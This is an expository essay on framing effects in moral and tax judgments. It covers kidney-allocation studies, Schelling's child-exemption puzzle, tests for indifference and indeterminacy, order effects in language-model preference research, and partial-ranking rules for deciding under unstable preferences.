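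Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate algorithm on each session. In the larger study, algorithms trained on different sessions from the same person agreed on about 79.6% of all possible pairs, while algorithms trained on different people agreed on about 73.4%. The researchers were surprised that the gap was so small, but the comparison is uneven because the algorithms for different people learned from all of each person's sessions rather than just one. Even when simulated participants always followed a fixed rule, algorithms trained on single sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time, so perhaps half of the apparent self-disagreement comes from the small samples.

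Neither study isolates the effect of presentation. When a pair came back on another day, the measure of stability combined any change in layout with changes in the day, the person's mood and the number of patients they had already judged. Comparing types of repeats could help separate these effects, because both the larger study and the follow-up showed each repeated pair twice per session, and chance must have put the patients on the same sides about half the time. Suppose answers differed in 15% of same-day repeats with the same sides, 18% of same-day repeats with the sides swapped, and 21% of different-day repeats with the same sides. Noise would then account for 15 percentage points, swapping the sides would add 3, and the passage of time would add 6.

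### Schelling's tax question

The economist Thomas Schelling found a case where people's answers contradict each other more directly. He told his students that the tax code grants a standard exemption for each child, and asked whether the exemption should be larger for the rich than for the poor. Almost all of them said no. He then pointed out that the law could instead treat families with children as the normal case and charge childless families extra. When he asked whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich, the students again said no.

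McCaffery and Baron (2003), in *Framing and Taxation*, used tax bills like these to test the effect:

| Couple's income | Tax with two children | Tax without children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $33,000 | $3,000 |

If the last column is a bonus for having children, the rich get three times as much as the poor, which seems unfair. If it is a surcharge for having none, the rich pay three times as much, which seems reasonable. If $d_{rich}$ and $d_{poor}$ are the two differences, the students' first answer requires $d_{rich} \le d_{poor}$ and their second requires $d_{poor} < d_{rich}$, so no tax law can satisfy both.

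Daniel Kahneman retells the story in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In the passage reprinted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Helping the Poor Is Not Intuitive*, he concludes that there is no underlying preference for the frame to distort, and that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". The students' simple rule of favoring the poor when in doubt gives opposite results depending on which family counts as normal.

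In the classroom version, a student could consistently want equal exemptions and also want the childless rich to pay more extra tax than the childless poor. An exemption is an amount of income that the government doesn't tax, so its value depends on the tax rate. An exemption of $3,000 saves a family $450 at a rate of 15% and $900 at 30%. McCaffery and Baron avoided this problem by stating both the bonus and the surcharge in dollars of tax.

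They still found the effect, but not in most people. Their 49 participants rated whether each bonus or surcharge was too much for the rich or too much for the poor. For bonuses and surcharges related to children, 19 people showed Schelling's pattern when the couple had one earner and 13 when it had two. One person showed the opposite pattern in each case. For similar questions about marriage, 10 and 13 people showed Schelling's pattern, and 3 and 5 showed the opposite. An earlier study of 219 employees of German firms didn't find the effect.

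The frame affected which amounts seemed right, but the ratings also depended on the amounts themselves. On average, participants thought the difference for the rich was too large when the amounts were $6,000 for the rich and $1,000 for the poor, and too small when they were $3,000 and $2,000. McCaffery and Baron found no consistent sign that this response to the amounts varied with the frame. Kahneman's conclusion is therefore too strong for this experiment.

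McCaffery and Baron suggest that people hold several ideals, such as helping children, avoiding penalties and making the rich pay more, and judge by whichever one the description brings to mind. In *Heuristics and Biases in Thinking about Tax* (2003), they connect this with an isolation effect, in which people concentrate on the most conspicuous part of a problem and neglect the rest. If this is right, a learner might find the same ideals under every frame but no stable trade-off between them.

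A table of tax bills can influence people's judgments even without the words "bonus" and "surcharge". In another of McCaffery and Baron's experiments, on the taxation of married couples, rearranging the rows of a table changed how people rated the same policies. One layout put married and unmarried couples next to each other, and the other put couples with one and two earners next to each other. People liked separate taxation of spouses better in the first layout, which made it easy to see that marriage didn't affect the bill.

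### Four explanations and how to test them

A verdict that still depends on the frame can have at least four explanations. The person may have a settled value and make errors in applying it. They may be indifferent between the options. They may not have had a value until the questions made them form one. Or there may be nothing, either in morality or in the person's values, that makes one verdict right. Two simple tests help to tell these apart:

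| Explanation | Repeating the question in one frame | Slightly improving one option |
|---|---|---|
| Random error around a settled value | Answers vary as much as they do between frames | The improved option becomes slightly more common |
| Indifference | Answers vary, or follow a habit such as choosing the left | The improved option wins in every frame |
| Values formed during questioning | Answers become steadier with practice | The effect depends on how far the value has formed |
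| Moral indeterminacy | Answers may be steady within each frame | The frame can still decide |

Suppose a person chooses Patient A with probability $p$ under one frame and $q$ under another. Two answers under different frames disagree with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two answers under the same frame disagree, on average over the two frames, with probability $p(1-p)+q(1-q)$. The difference is

$$(p-q)^2$$

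For $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.3$, answers disagree with probability 0.66 between frames and 0.30 within them, a difference of 0.36. If the difference is zero, the frame has no effect and the changes are noise, as Clayton and colleagues assumed for left-right swaps. The learner can then find the usual answer by repeating the question. If the difference is not zero, the person may still have a settled value that one of the frames distorts, but repeating the question won't show which frame does so.

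Indifferent people might choose at random, but this is unlikely to explain all of the instability. If someone answered at random 20 times, their more frequent choice would make up 59% of their answers on average, and would be below 70% nearly nine times out of ten. In one of the controversial kidney pairs, 9 of 55 people were below 70%. (The table with these figures includes three more people than the main analysis.) Those nine people gave roughly half of the changed answers, and the rest came from people who clearly leaned towards one patient.

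The small improvement test is more direct. As with the 201st survivor in the disease problem, the researcher could add a month to Patient A's expected gain in life and see whether the verdict now favors A under every frame. Noise can hide the effect of a single month, so the researcher should repeat the question and try several sizes of improvement.

The test has limits even without noise. A person with a settled value might still follow the frame because it affects their judgment more than a month of life does, and this would look just like indeterminacy. Philosophers often use the test to show that two options are incomparable, but *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out that the same result could arise because "better than" is vague.

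The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic have argued that people often construct their values while answering questions, especially about unfamiliar matters. Few people have a ready-made view on how many years of waiting outweigh one elderly dependent. Keswani and colleagues found that their steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. If they had formed values, they should still rely on fewer features after a rest, but if they were only tired, the change should wear off.

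A value that forms under one frame may also remain influenced by it. To check this, a researcher could randomly assign people to a starting frame, let their answers settle and then switch everyone to the other frame. If the groups end up with steady but different verdicts, the questionnaire has partly created the values it was supposed to measure.

Moral indeterminacy is the hardest of the four to establish. Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* describes a zygote that develops in an artificial incubator until it is a child who could survive alone. At some point people would give it a higher moral status than a cat, but it is hard to believe that this happens in a particular millisecond. It can also be unclear how a clear principle applies, as when someone thinks that breaking a promise is always wrong but it is unclear whether anyone made one.

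Philosophers disagree about where such vagueness comes from. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that moral realists, who believe in moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, should locate it in those facts and not in language. Sud, in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, replies that a realist can still explain it by the meaning of moral words. This dispute matters less to a learner than the difference between whether a person has a settled value and whether there is a moral fact. Experiments on a person's answers can provide evidence about the first but not the second, because people can answer consistently when a question has no right answer and waver when it has one.

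### Order effects as indifference in language models

Researchers who study AI models' preferences have to choose between the same explanations. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They then tried to represent each model's choices by giving every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it. Some models always answered "A" to certain pairs, whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. They average over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split.

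Their main example is a choice between a car and $3,000, where GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the money to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders. When they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. This resembles the small improvement test, but the steps are too large to show a tie. Let $u$ be the utility of the money minus that of the car, and let $b$ be the pull of the first position. The model chooses the money when $u+b>0$ if the money comes first, and when $u-b>0$ if it comes second. It therefore always answers "A" when

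$$-b < u < b$$

Suppose GPT-4o values the car at $4,000, and listing an option first adds $1,500 to its value. GPT-4o would then answer "A" in both orders for any amount between $2,500 and $5,500. That includes $3,000, even though it values the car $1,000 more. It would still choose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. These invented values fit all the published answers without GPT-4o being indifferent between the car and $3,000. Offering $3,100 would be a better test of indifference, because a model that was indifferent at exactly $3,000 should take the money in both orders.

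Mazeika and colleagues also report that averaging over both orders helps the fitted utilities predict answers that weren't used to fit them. They call this strong evidence for indifference, but averaging would also help if position were an ordinary bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position mostly affects choices between options of similar utility. This fits either explanation, since a constant bias toward one position would also change the answer only when the options are close. If the effect is a constant bias, averaging can record small but real preferences as ties.

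Some current models still show large order effects, although Mazeika and colleagues expected these to become rarer as models grew. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models chose which of two attributes a future update should improve. Order had almost no effect on GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B, but Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B picked a different winner when the order changed in nearly half of decisive comparisons. Such changes count as ties in this paper too, which moves the affected models' scores towards 50%.

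A model could be allowed to answer that it can't decide, but *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models almost never gave that answer on one task where the information about someone's preferences didn't settle a comparison. A model's failure to report a tie or a gap is therefore weak evidence that it has neither.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose a different explanation, that a model has several rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Such a model could choose each option half the time without being indifferent in any single answer. They tested seven open-weight models on questions including whom a runaway car should kill. If a model had one ranking plus random noise, and chose X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time, it would choose X over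 Z at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the prompt and the order stayed the same.

Several rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the models may have plural preferences, but their results on factual questions are a reason for caution. Describing one small model's answers about which of two cities is larger took the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings, compared with 2.4 for its moral choices. Cities have only one correct order of size, so at least some of the extra rankings must describe patterns of error.

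### Keeping only what no frame reverses

A learner can keep some information without knowing which explanation is right. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, handle inconsistent choices with a cautious rule that never overrules a consistent one. Roughly, option X ranks above option Y if people never choose Y when X is available.

Suppose childless couples on low incomes pay $1,000 more tax than parents on low incomes. A person ranks three options for how much more childless couples on high incomes should pay than parents on high incomes: $1,000 (A), $4,000 (B) and $15,000 (C). The ranking is A, B, C when the question is about a bonus for parents, and B, A, C when it is about a surcharge for the childless. C comes last both times, so the learner can rank it below A and B. The order of A and B changes with the frame, so it remains undecided.

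If the person always prefers amounts closer to their favorite, the learner can infer more. The favorite is $1,000 under one frame and $4,000 under the other, so under both frames the person prefers $1,000 to $500 and $4,000 to $6,000. The two frames give opposite rankings for every pair of amounts from $1,000 to $4,000, so the learner can narrow the defensible answers to that range but can't identify a best one.

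The rule also avoids cycles among three options if people are asked about all three together. If it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, a person offered all three could never choose any of them, because each would lose to another. The kidney studies, like the comparison of moral violations by Wasson and colleagues, used only pairs, and pairwise choices can form the same cycle under every frame.

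Requiring that a person never give a contrary answer is too strict for noisy data. With 20 answers and a 1% chance of a slip on each, a person with a perfectly clear preference has an 18% chance of giving at least one contrary answer, which would leave the comparison open. It makes more sense to rank X above Y if the person chooses X well over half the time under each frame separately. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of AI models' taste, applies a strict version with two presentations, counting an answer as correct only if it is correct in both orders. Random guessing then scores 25%, and a model that always picks the same position scores zero.

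Under the rule, the ranking no longer covers every pair, and the missing pairs are the ones for which people most need advice. For the kidney pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, the rule mostly confirms what a learner could have found out by asking once. For the three controversial pairs in the larger study, only 15 to 23 of the 55 people gave the same answer every time. Boerstler and colleagues point out that hard cases also reveal the most about where a person draws the line between two claims, so a learner who leaves them out knows least about the part of the person's values that is hardest to guess.

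### Deciding when the ranking has a gap

The kidney still has to go to someone, even when the ranking is only partial. A system could rule out every option that ranks below another and pick any of the rest. This is enough when the remaining options are nearly tied, but it can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose A+ is a slightly better version of A, and B is unranked against both. A system that may pick freely between unranked options could exchange A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with something worse than it started with. To prevent this, the system has to keep a record of the options it has given up and rule out any option that ranks below one of them.

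Filling a gap by doing nothing favors whatever arrangement already exists, so it is not neutral. McCaffery and Baron found that people resist changes to a tax system whichever policy they start from.

The system could instead return the choice to people, such as a hospital's transplant committee. They can ask for more information, give reasons and answer to the patients for the result. But if the committee sees only one description of the case, it may reproduce the frame effect with more authority. A better procedure would give different members different descriptions at first, then show all of them both versions before they decide. This takes a lot of work. If 15% of 10,000 comparisons are open, the committee has 1,500 cases to discuss, which may be acceptable for kidneys but not for most of the questions people put to a chatbot.

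If people form their values while they deliberate, the committee's decision may create a standard that didn't exist before. It is still reasonable to ask the committee, provided its members have the authority to set a standard and know that they are setting one.

Randomizing gives each remaining patient an equal chance, which seems fair if neither has a stronger claim. Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients are not indifferent even when the person deciding is, so a real lottery is better than a habit of choosing the patient on the left. A lottery wastes information, though, if the person has a settled value and merely makes errors. Someone who chooses A 86% of the time probably favors A, but a fair coin would give A the kidney only half the time. The learner should therefore test for random error before using a lottery.

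A lottery suits the tax question less well. Drawing separately for each family would give identical families different tax bills, so the government would have to draw once for the whole country. Few voters would accept a tax policy chosen this way, but a single survey with arbitrary wording is not obviously better. If the public's answer depends on whether the question mentions a bonus or a surcharge, whoever writes the question can choose the policy, whereas nobody can choose the result of a fair draw.
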